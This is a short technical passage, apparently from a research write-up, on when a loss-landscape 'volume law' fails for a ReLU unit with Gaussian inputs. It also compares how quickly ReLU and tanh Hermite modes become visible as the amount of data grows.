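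The volume law itself can fail when inputs are normally distributed, because they are then unbounded. Take the single unit ReLU(wx − 1), again with target zero. At w = 0 its output is zero for every input, and for small positive w its output is nonzero only when x exceeds 1/w. Ignoring slowly varying factors, the loss is e^(−1/(2w²)). All its derivatives are zero at w = 0, so w looks like a free direction in the Taylor series, but the loss rises on both sides. The interval where the loss is below a tolerance ε extends to about 1/√(2 log(1/ε)). Reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ shortens it only by a factor of √2. The limiting λ is zero, but the interval still shrinks as (log 1/ε)^(−1/2). Matching this to the theorem's formula would require a multiplicity of one half, and the theorem allows only whole numbers.

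ReLU's kink also makes output modes become visible faster as the amount of data grows. Vaintrob notes that functions like ReLU have less extreme spectra than tanh. For a ReLU unit with a bias, the squared Hermite coefficients fall roughly as k^(−5/2) rather than exponentially. Ignoring constants, modes up to about k = 40 are visible at 10,000 data points and up to about k = 250 at a million, compared with 7 and 19 for tanh. A ReLU network can therefore have many more visible constraints at ordinary data sizes, although units that are switched off or duplicate other units' functions may keep its count much lower.
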